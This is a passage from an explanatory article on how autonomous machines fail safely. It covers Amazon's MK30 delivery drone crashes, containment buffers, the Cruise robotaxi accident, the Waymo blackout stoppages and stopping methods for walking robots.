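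A landing of this kind takes time and space. On a normal delivery, ESA allows 30 seconds for the MK30 to slow from cruising speed to a hover, and another 27 to descend from 140 feet to 13. An emergency landing is presumably quicker, but the drone must still be able to hover while it looks for somewhere to land. Amazon's guidance for deliveries rules out any person, animal or object within 5 metres of the delivery point. If the same clearance applied to emergencies, the drone would have to find an empty circle 10 metres across, which many suburban streets don't have.

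### Losing the radio link or the satellites

An autonomous delivery drone doesn't need a radio link to steer, because it follows a route stored on board. If the link drops, the drone can fly as well as before, but the operators can no longer send it warnings or redirect it. Landing immediately in an unknown place would usually be more dangerous than carrying on, so the drone commonly waits a set time for the link to return, then finishes the flight or goes home along a route that the operator fixed before takeoff. The route has to be predictable because nobody can contact the drone to change it. Completing the delivery is harder to justify than flying home, because if a child ran into the garden, the drone would have to detect the child and stop its descent without help from the operators.

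A network outage can cut the link to every drone in an area at once, and if they all return to base, they arrive together. Each of Amazon's depots has four sets of launch and landing pads. Suppose twenty drones come back at once and crews need two minutes to clear each pad. The last four would wait about eight minutes, so a battery reserve based on one drone returning alone would be too small.

Losing satellite positioning is more serious, because the drone can no longer be sure where home is. It can estimate its movement from its accelerometers, but a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared would make that estimate wrong by about 4 kilometres after 6.7 minutes. To get home from the edge of its range, the drone therefore needs another reference, such as a camera that tracks the ground or matches it to a map. Landing is also difficult without one, because a drone that cannot measure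 its movement over the ground drifts with the wind. In a breeze of 5 metres per second, it would drift 135 metres during a 27-second descent.

Designers can't treat the loss of satellite positioning and the loss of the operator link as independent, because a jammer may block both signals at once. If a drone relies on its operators when satellite positioning fails, and on satellite positioning when the link fails, losing both leaves it with only the fallbacks its own sensors can support. A false satellite signal can be worse than none, because the drone keeps calculating a believable position and doesn't start a fallback.

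### Why falling is a poor safe state

The MK30 weighs up to about 82 pounds (37 kilograms) and often cruises at 200 feet (61 metres). If its motors stop at that height, the time to reach the ground, the speed on arrival and the energy, ignoring air resistance, are:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}} \approx 3.5 \text{ s}, \qquad v = gt \approx 35 \text{ m/s}, \qquad E = mgh \approx 22 \text{ kJ}$$

For comparison, the EU's rules for one class of light drone use a limit of 80 joules on the energy a collision may transmit to a person's head. A falling MK30 would transmit only part of its energy to a person it hit, but even one per cent would be 220 joules.

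The figure of 22 kilojoules is also for a drone that falls from a hover. One that loses power at cruising speed has another 17 kilojoules from its forward motion, and it keeps moving forward as it falls:

$$d = v_{\text{cruise}}\,t \approx 30 \times 3.5 \approx 106 \text{ metres}$$

The drone lands about a football pitch's length from where it failed, in a spot nobody has chosen. The danger can continue after impact. When an MK30 hit a crane in Arizona in 2025, its battery came out and caught fire on the ground.

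### Parachutes and lighter drones

A parachute removes most of the impact energy. If it slows the MK30's descent to 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone hits the ground with about 1.7 kilojoules, compared with 39 for a fall from cruise without a parachute. The slower impact could still injure someone. The descent from 61 metres takes about 12 seconds, during which the wind carries the drone nearly 100 metres, possibly onto a road.

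Parachutes also need height to open. If the canopy needs 30 metres, then on ESA's timings an MK30 is too low to use it for about 36 seconds of each delivery. It spends those seconds over the customer's garden, including four at 13 feet while it drops the parcel. A drone falling from 13 feet hits the ground after 0.9 seconds with about 1.4 kilojoules of energy. The parachute is therefore most useful in cruise and gives no protection when the drone is closest to the customer.

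The three best-known delivery companies handle in-flight failures differently. Zipline's original drone is a small fixed-wing plane that can't hover and descend to a clear patch of ground, and it carries a parachute for emergencies. Its newer model hovers at about 300 feet and lowers the parcel in a small tethered craft. This keeps the aircraft well above garden wires and leaves more time to respond to a failure. But if every response fails, the aircraft falls for 4.3 seconds and hits the ground at about 42 metres per second.

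Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, relies more on low weight for safety. Its established model weighs about 5 kilograms and lowers parcels on a line from about 7 metres. A drone of that weight falling from the MK30's cruising height would hit the ground with about 3 kilojoules of energy, less than a seventh of the MK30's. This protection does not depend on a working detector or parachute, but the low weight limits what the drone can carry.

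Even a controlled landing can go wrong if the drone lands in the wrong place. In September 2022 a Wing drone made a controlled precautionary landing, as designed, but came down on an overhead power line in Browns Plains, a suburb south of Brisbane, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity.

### Keeping a failing drone inside a known area

When no response can save the aircraft, the operator can still limit where it comes down through containment, the measures that keep a failing drone inside the area where it was allowed to fly. Many drones have a geofence, a boundary that the drone is programmed not to cross. But the autopilot usually enforces the geofence, so if the autopilot fails, the drone may fly through it. Stronger designs add a separate device that can cut the motors even if the autopilot has failed.

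European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities, to assess how a drone operation handles failures. SORA divides the airspace into layers. The drone flies its planned route in the innermost layer, the flight geography. Around this is the contingency volume, where a drone that has strayed uses a fallback such as holding or returning. Together these two layers make up the operational volume. If the drone is about to leave the operational volume, the operator or the drone itself ends the flight, and the drone should come down in the ground-risk buffer, a strip of land outside that volume.

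The simplest way to size the buffer is the one-to-one rule, which makes it as wide as the drone's height. For an MK30 at 61 metres, that gives 61 metres. A falling drone travels further than its own height whenever its speed exceeds

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gh}{2}} \approx 17 \text{ m/s}$$

and the MK30 cruises at 30. If cutting the motors takes a time $t_{\text{cut}}$ of one second, the buffer needs to be

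$$d = v\left(t_{\text{cut}} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}\right) = 30 \times (1 + 3.5) \approx 136 \text{ metres}$$

The right width depends on how the flight ends. The delays, wind and glide performance below are assumptions for the example, not Amazon's figures:

| How the flight ends | Assumptions | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one rule | Height only | 61 m |
| Motors stop and the drone falls | 1 s delay | 136 m |
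| Parachute | Opens after 2 s, sinks at 5 m/s, wind of 8 m/s | 158 m |
| Motors stop and the drone glides | 1 s delay, 5 m forward for each metre of height | 335 m |

Descending by parachute requires a wider buffer than falling without one, but makes the impact much weaker. Gliding requires the widest buffer, which is a problem for winged drones. A device that cuts the motors may also have to move the control surfaces so that the drone spirals down instead of gliding out of the buffer.

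A 12-kilometre route with a 136-metre buffer on each side covers about 3.3 square kilometres. No suburb has an empty strip of that size, so the operator has to include the people who live in or pass through the buffers when assessing the risk from a falling drone.

SORA requires stronger containment when there are more people on the land beyond the buffer, for example beside a stadium. A strict version of the requirement, from an earlier edition of the method, says that no single failure may take the drone outside the buffer and that the chance of leaving the operational volume must stay below one in 10,000 per flight hour. If a company makes 6,000 ten-minute flights a day, or 1,000 flight hours, a fleet exactly at that limit would have a drone leave its operational volume about every ten days, and the separate cut-off would have to work each time.

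A cut-off that triggers too easily is also dangerous. In the Pendleton crashes of December 2024, two MK30s stopped their motors in mid-air, which had the same effect as a flight termination, although nobody had ordered one.

### Amazon's emergency landing in practice

Amazon tested the safe contingent landing of its MK30 drone at Pendleton on 21 February 2025. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, staff placed a cart in the delivery area as an obstacle, then flew a small commercial drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed, damaging its fuselage and wing struts.

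The trigger worked, because the MK30 detected an aircraft above it and moved away, but the landing failed when the drone descended onto an obstacle that Amazon had put there for it to avoid. The set-up was demanding, with one hazard above the drone and another below. The second takeoff is more worrying, because a system has to stay in its safe state, and this drone was on the ground with its emergency over when it started climbing with possible collision damage. A simple rule that keeps the motors off after an emergency landing until a person resets them would have prevented the second takeoff.

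The NTSB found that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. Neither statement explains why the drone took off again. The software may never have registered a landing, since a drone lying against a cart might not meet the usual conditions for one, but the board published no evidence for this or any other explanation.

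The landing went better in Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025. An MK30 was climbing out of a customer's garden after a delivery when it clipped an overhead internet cable. A Reuters story, carried by Aaj News as *FAA probes Amazon drone after it downs internet cable in Texas*, cites video of one of the six propellers tangled in the line, after which the motors shut down and the drone made "a controlled descent". If all the motors had stopped at once, the descent could not have been controlled for long, so either some kept running or the drone was already close to the ground. The propellers had minor damage and nobody was hurt. Amazon reported the event itself and paid to repair the cable.

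On 4 February 2026 another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, near Dallas. A resident filmed it moving slowly towards the wall before debris fell. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026) reports that the propellers were still turning as smoke rose from the wreck, although firefighters found no fire. Amazon said that the drone had been in vertical flight but did not mention a safe contingent landing. Whatever caused the crash, the motors did not switch off promptly once the drone was on the ground, which is the last step of any fallback. Spinning propellers beside a damaged battery endanger anyone who comes to help.

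The most recent crash closely resembles the one in Waco. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 delivered a bottle of shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, and struck a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. This time it lost a propeller. In *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, Kimmins (2026) quotes the customer, who had predicted the collision: "It's going to come up under that wire." The drone wobbled into a neighbour's garage, damaged the roof and ended up tangled in power lines, but again nobody was hurt.

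It is unclear whether the drone attempted a safe contingent landing, but the method is poorly suited to this kind of accident. A drone that loses control at 6 metres reaches the ground in 1.1 seconds. The tests on small quadrotors showed that software can detect a lost propeller in about a tenth of that time, but a drone has to hover for a while to scan for a clear landing spot. A six-rotor aircraft can sometimes keep flying on five rotors, but it may not be able to with a cable dragging on it.

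Avoiding the cable would have been better than any fallback. A cable one centimetre thick, seen from 10 metres away, is only about one pixel wide to a camera that spreads 2,000 pixels across a 90-degree view. But the MK30 normally descends and climbs vertically over the delivery point, so it had probably passed the cable on the way down without touching it. A small sideways shift between the descent and the climb may have been enough to cause the collision. If so, retracing the descent more exactly, or checking overhead before climbing, might prevent some of these strikes even without better cameras.

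The risk of flying low near houses comes from the delivery method as well as the software. The MK30 has to descend and climb through the height of garden wires on every delivery. A drone that stays at 300 feet and lowers the parcel on a line avoids this, although the line can still snag.

Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's report that the NTSB was gathering information but had not decided whether to investigate. A later summary in Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) lists both the NTSB and the FAA as investigating. Neither agency has announced a cause.

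### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The crane was stationary, the weather was clear and the wind calm. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the board's records, gives the timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
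| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | First drone leaves the depot |
| 09:49:03 | First drone's data stops, about 150 feet from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | Second drone leaves on a similar route |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends |

Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane that went up just after the morning scan could stand for about five hours before the next one. The planned route was at about 200 feet and the crane reached roughly 197, which left no useful margin even if both numbers were exact. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit the crane lower, at 150 to 165 feet.

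The onboard sensors should have been the next protection. ESA says the MK30 has "detect and avoid" technology and is "independently safe". But much of the US aviation work on detection concerns other aircraft, and GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) found that drone operators with FAA waivers for long-distance flights relied mostly on receiving the position signals that aircraft broadcast. A crane broadcasts no such signal, so a drone has to detect it with its own sensors. At 30 metres per second, it has to do so from well over 100 metres away to stop in time, unless it can turn or climb instead.

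In its final seconds, the second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 in four seconds, about six times as fast as a normal vertical landing. This was probably the fall after the collision, because the drone's last recorded position was about 160 feet beyond the crane. But according to FLYING Magazine, the preliminary findings did not establish whether the descent began before the impact.

The second drone to crash was still at the depot for seven minutes and 22 seconds after the first one's data ended. Keeping it there would not have required perception, a parachute or a decision in flight. An automatic rule could have suspended departures on a route as soon as a drone on it disappeared unexpectedly. Even after takeoff, the operators had about a minute and 40 seconds to recall the second drone. Published information does not show when Amazon's staff learned of the first crash or whether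 they had such a rule.

The sequence shows a gap in a ladder designed for one aircraft at a time. The second drone may have had no fault of its own to detect. The sign of danger was the loss of another drone, which only a system monitoring the whole fleet could have acted on. A rule that kept waiting drones on the ground whenever another lost its radio link would cause some unnecessary delays, because radio links fail more often than drones crash. But a drone waiting on the ground is already in a safe state, so a false alarm would only make a few parcels late.

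In AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*, however, Amazon says its internal review found no problem with the drones or their supporting technology, and that it would change its procedures to account for moving obstacles. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025) reports that flights were to restart two days after the collisions. Better scans would help, but if both drones worked as designed and still flew into a stationary crane, the design didn't adequately account for cranes.

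The NTSB classified its Tolleson investigation as Class 3. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, this type of investigation looks for the safety issues underlying an accident. The board's factual records for both drones on NTSB Reports contain the timeline but no probable cause. They leave the two main questions open: what the drones' sensors registered as they approached the crane, and what the operators knew before the second takeoff.

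### How often this happens

Crash reports alone can't show how safe the drones are, because a handful of accidents could come from ten thousand flights or ten million. After the Michigan crash, Amazon said its drones made nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to Slashdot, or nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to Kimmins. These may be the same if each flight carries one parcel. Amazon also said it had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year". At 6,000 a day from January, it would have delivered nearly two million by late November, so the daily figure must describe recent traffic, not the 2026 average.

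News reports describe two MK30 crashes in commercial service in 2026, in Richardson and Huntington Woods. If "hundreds of thousands" of deliveries means 200,000 to 900,000, the rate is one crash per 100,000 to 450,000 deliveries. Because this estimate rests on only two crashes, the true rate could be about three times as high, and other crashes may have gone unreported. At 6,000 deliveries a day, the estimated rates mean a crash every 17 to 75 days. Amazon aims to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by 2030, and the same rates would then mean 1,100 to 5,000 crashes a year.

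None of the reported crashes injured anybody, which is reassuring about those crashes but less so about the injury rate. Zero injuries in 900,000 deliveries would still be compatible with a true rate of one injury per 300,000 deliveries.

There is no reliable crash rate for delivery drones in 2025. When Amazon's drones hit the crane in Tolleson and the cable in Waco, the company's most recent public figure was that it had passed 100 deliveries in 2023. Zipline and Wing had together completed more than two million deliveries by November 2025, according to FLYING Magazine, but comparing the three companies would require crash counts collected in the same way for each. Federal investigations don't provide those counts. GAO reports that the NTSB opened only 37 domestic drone investigations between 2006 and October 2024, and the board declined to investigate the Waco collision because it fell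 below the board's threshold.

The public record doesn't show how many times Amazon's drones have attempted a safe contingent landing, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. It has one clear success, in Waco, and one failed test, at Pendleton. There could have been hundreds of unreported, uneventful landings in car parks and fields, or very few.

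## Machines that cannot simply stop: driverless cars and walking robots

A driverless car can stop as a fallback without falling, unlike a drone, but a stopped car is safe only if nothing hits it and nobody urgently needs the road. A walking robot, like a drone, falls when it loses power.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a car tries to reach when it can't continue its trip. A Level 3 car may ask a human driver to take over, but a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach that state by itself.

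The term "minimal risk condition" in SAE J3016 is misleading. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. The remaining risk need not be the lowest possible, and J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could therefore qualify.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for how a car brings itself to a stop. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions. When such a system meets a situation it can't handle, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, it must make the warning more insistent. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre",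 no sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the distance from the request to the standstill is

$$d = v\,t_{\text{wait}} + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 36.1 \times 10 + \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} \approx 361 + 163 = 524 \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t_{\text{wait}}$ the ten-second wait and $b$ the braking rate. The whole sequence takes 19 seconds. From 60 km/h, the limit in the original version of the regulation, the car needs only about 200 metres. Neither number in the rule is a strict cap. Ten seconds is the shortest wait, so a manufacturer can allow longer, and the car may brake harder than 4 m/s² for a moment to rouse the driver, or for longer after a severe failure.

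The car covers more than two-thirds of the 524 metres before it begins the manoeuvre, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it can still drive safely for at least ten seconds after it detects most faults. For a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the regulation lets the car start the manoeuvre immediately. If it can still brake at 4 m/s², it stops in 163 metres. An imminent collision triggers a separate emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

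### Where to stop

Under the regulation, the car should stop wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. A robotaxi in a city has similar options, and as with the drone's ladder of responses, the more ambitious ones need more of the machine to be working:

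| Response | What must still work | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Brakes, enough steering to stay in lane | Passengers, drivers coming up behind, people waiting for an ambulance |
| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and rear, accurate position | Cyclists, pedestrians, drivers in the next lane |
| Drive on to a safer place | Nearly everything | Everyone along the rest of the route |

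Stopping in lane is the simplest response for the car but passes much of the danger to other drivers. A driver following at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 metres to stop. If the stationary car is just around a bend, that driver may not see it in time.

Driving on after a fault can be safer than stopping in traffic. Suppose a car loses one of its two steering motors, and the other fails on average once in 10,000 hours. Driving another two kilometres at 60 km/h takes two minutes, so the chance of losing the second motor on the way is about one in 300,000. Standing in a live motorway lane for two minutes is probably more dangerous. But this comparison is valid only if the car has identified the fault correctly and the two motors fail independently.

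### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, drove through a San Francisco junction next to a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her, threw her into the robotaxi's path and drove off.

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from Exponent's report and a companion report by a law firm:

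| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
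| By 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, with the pedestrian still underneath |

The robotaxi dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h, and she was seriously injured. It could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, but the fallback failed only after the impact.

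Any fallback has three steps, detecting, deciding and acting, and the error arose in detection. The software detected a collision but misidentified it as a side impact, partly because the car's own body hid the pedestrian from its lidar. It then applied its rule for side impacts, which was to pull over out of traffic, and the motor and steering carried this out correctly. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also misjudged its location, so it failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The manoeuvre that injured her was therefore unnecessary even under the car's own rule.

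This misdiagnosis led to an injury because the decision rule allowed the car to move again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped, and their delayed video showed the pedestrian on the bonnet. Waiting for them would only have blocked one lane of a city street for a few more seconds. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision, and says that a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it.

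The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because one of her legs was resisting a wheel, the wheel spun, and the software reacted to the slip. Without that reaction, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Its left camera had shown her legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected them and never classified them as part of a person.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the accident falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. Its report is heavily redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it is as favourable to Cruise as possible. But its findings that the car misread the collision and made a needless manoeuvre are damaging to Cruise, so there is little reason to doubt them.

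Cruise later recalled the software. According to the closing document from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the defect affected 950 vehicles and made them pull over after some collisions when they should have stayed where they were. Earlier in 2023, stranded Cruise cars had blocked San Francisco streets and drawn heavy criticism, and Koopman suggests this gave the company a reason to design its cars to get out of traffic quickly.

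### Eight hundred cars asking for help

A car that stays put until a person clears it to move avoids Cruise's mistake, but somebody has to be available to clear it. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

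Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is probably the number of stops rather than cars.

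The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, more than four for every long stop, and some of those stops may have happened elsewhere. That is a reasonable record for a single car in a blackout, but together the stops caused a serious obstruction. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's representative had earlier told the regulator that this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

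The cars all depended on the same remote staff. Suppose a fleet has $N$ cars, each of which drives for a time $t_{\text{drive}}$ before it needs an answer, and the staff can answer $\mu$ requests a minute. If requests arrive faster than that, each car's wait settles at about

$$t_{\text{wait}} = \frac{N}{\mu} - t_{\text{drive}}$$

A fleet of 800 cars might have ten remote workers who can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On an ordinary day, if each car needs help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive per minute, and the staff can easily keep up. In a blackout, if each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, the staff can answer each car only once every 40 minutes (800/20), so each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for 30. Three-quarters of the fleet is then standing still at any moment. Avoiding the queue would take about 40 workers, most of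 whom would have nothing to do on other days. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars it has per remote worker.

A safety case for one car can miss this problem. If each of 829 cars independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, the chance of finding ten or more stuck together would be about one in 50 million. That calculation no longer applies in a blackout, because all the cars need help at once. A blackout can also cut cars off from remote workers, and hiring more workers doesn't fix that. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Waymo's own facilities lost power that afternoon.

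Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the cars and the remote staff treat each vehicle as independent.

Waymo's cars detected the first dark traffic lights around noon. Requests for help surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5.55 p.m. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Only someone watching the whole fleet could have seen the warning sign, as with the two drones that hit the same crane in Arizona.

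### Changes since the blackout

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to ask before crossing, as a Waymo director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Removing the human check also removes the queue, but it makes safety at a dark junction depend on the car's judgement alone. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this judgement is good enough, but a remote worker had confirmed some of them.

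The change also addresses only one cause of mass stoppages. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026. Some ran out of battery, and tow trucks had to remove them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. A waiting robotaxi keeps its computers and sensors running, so like a hovering drone it can wait only as long as its battery lasts. A car low on charge needs to leave the road before it joins a traffic jam, because it may not be able to leave afterwards.

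A larger stoppage happened in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, apparently without any outside trigger. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2026) reports that it affected at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu, and that cars stopped in the middle of roads. Police blamed a "system failure". *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours.

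Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suspected that a problem with cloud communication or the cars' algorithms had triggered a "safe stop" in many vehicles at once, but nobody has confirmed this. If the analysts are right, the fallback caused the obstruction, because a shared fault made the cars stop wherever they were. A less disruptive rule would let a car that loses its cloud connection, but can otherwise drive normally, continue to the nearest side street or car park before stopping.

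China suspended new robotaxi licences in April, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. It resumed issuing permits in some cities after a safety review, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

California's rules target fleets more directly. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists training and permit requirements for remote staff, mandatory reporting of immobilised vehicles, and a power to limit a company's fleet size. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Local officials can also declare an area off limits during an emergency, and Automotive Fleet reports that companies then have two minutes to direct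 their cars to leave it.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. They should shorten delays like the one in December, when Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. But the two-minute limit applies only to giving the order, which a car with a flat battery or no signal can't carry out. The power to limit fleet size may matter more in the long run, because more cars can stall at once in a larger fleet.

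### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Pressing the emergency-stop button on an ordinary industrial machine usually makes it safer, because a machine without power soon stops moving. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so if someone cuts the power, it falls on whatever is next to it.

The time this takes depends on the robot's height and on how far it is already leaning. For a rigid robot that pivots around its feet from rest, with its weight concentrated at a height $L$, the time to reach the ground is roughly

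$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\;\ln\frac{3.3}{\theta_0}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta_0$ is the initial lean in radians. With $L$ at 0.9 metres and a lean of two degrees, the fall takes about 1.4 seconds. With a lean of ten degrees, it takes 0.9 seconds. If the joints go limp and the legs fold, the body can drop in less than half a second. A 70-kilogram robot releases about 620 joules in such a fall, and the person most likely to be within reach is the one who pressed the button.

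Machine-safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt and then loses power. In a category 2 stop, it comes to a controlled halt but the power stays on. A walking robot could use category 1 by crouching or sitting before its motors switch off, or category 2 by standing still and continuing to balance. Both require working motors and a working balance controller, which may be the parts that have failed.

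A controlled crouch that takes two seconds is too slow if the robot's arm is crushing somebody's hand, so the arm has to stop or release at once while the legs keep balancing. Stopping a heavy arm abruptly can tip the robot over, so the balance controller has to allow for that. If the controller has failed and the robot is thrashing, cutting the power may be the least harmful option. A sensible design would therefore attempt the controlled stop first, with an independent monitor that cuts the power if the robot doesn't begin the stop within a fraction of a second.

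Mechanical design can make it easier to stop a walking robot safely. Brakes that lock the joints when the power fails would keep a four-legged robot standing, provided all its feet were on the ground, but a two-legged robot in mid-stride would still topple. The dependable way to protect people from such a robot is to keep them further away than its height plus the distance it might travel before falling.

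Existing safety standards largely fail to cover robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The proposed remedy is ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO, the international standards body, defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels.

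The project is meant to cover all significant hazards of such robots, both in normal use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO's public summary does not prescribe a particular way of stopping. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their workplaces. In June 2026 ISO listed the first part as a committee draft out for consultation, several stages before publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version that began in January 2026 and could eventually help manufacturers comply with EU machinery law.

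The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Employers there can mark out the area a robot might fall into and train staff to keep clear of it. The standard will not cover a humanoid robot in a family kitchen, where a small child is much less likely to keep a safe distance than a trained warehouse worker.

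## Correcting an error without stopping

A drone with a dead motor can't pause in mid-air, so its best response is often to keep flying on its remaining motors. Engineers call this self-correction, and they use the same term when a robot picks up a cup that slipped from its gripper or a language model revises its own answer. The three cases differ mainly in how much information the machine can get about its error. A drone can measure the effect of each correction within milliseconds. A robot has to determine why it dropped the cup before it tries again. A language model rereading its own answer often has no new information.

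### Flying on three motors

A quadrotor has four motors and four things to control: lift, roll (tilting sideways), pitch (tilting forwards or backwards) and yaw (turning the nose left or right). Two diagonally opposite propellers turn clockwise and the other two anticlockwise, so the twisting forces they exert on the body cancel out. The flight software has to find four thrusts that produce the lift and torques it wants, a calculation called control allocation:

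$$\begin{bmatrix} T \\ \tau_{\text{roll}} \\ \tau_{\text{pitch}} \\ \tau_{\text{yaw}} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & l & 0 & -l \\ -l & 0 & l & 0 \\ \kappa & -\kappa & \kappa & -\kappa \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} f_1 \\ f_2 \\ f_3 \\ f_4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $f_1$ to $f_4$ are the thrusts, numbered around the aircraft, $l$ is the length of each arm and $\kappa$ is the torque a propeller produces per unit of thrust. If motor 4 stops, three thrusts have to satisfy four equations, which is generally impossible. Motor 2, opposite the failed motor, must slow down or it will roll the aircraft over. Motors 1 and 3 then carry most of the weight, and because they turn the same way, they spin the body. The software therefore stops controlling yaw and continues to control total thrust, roll and pitch.

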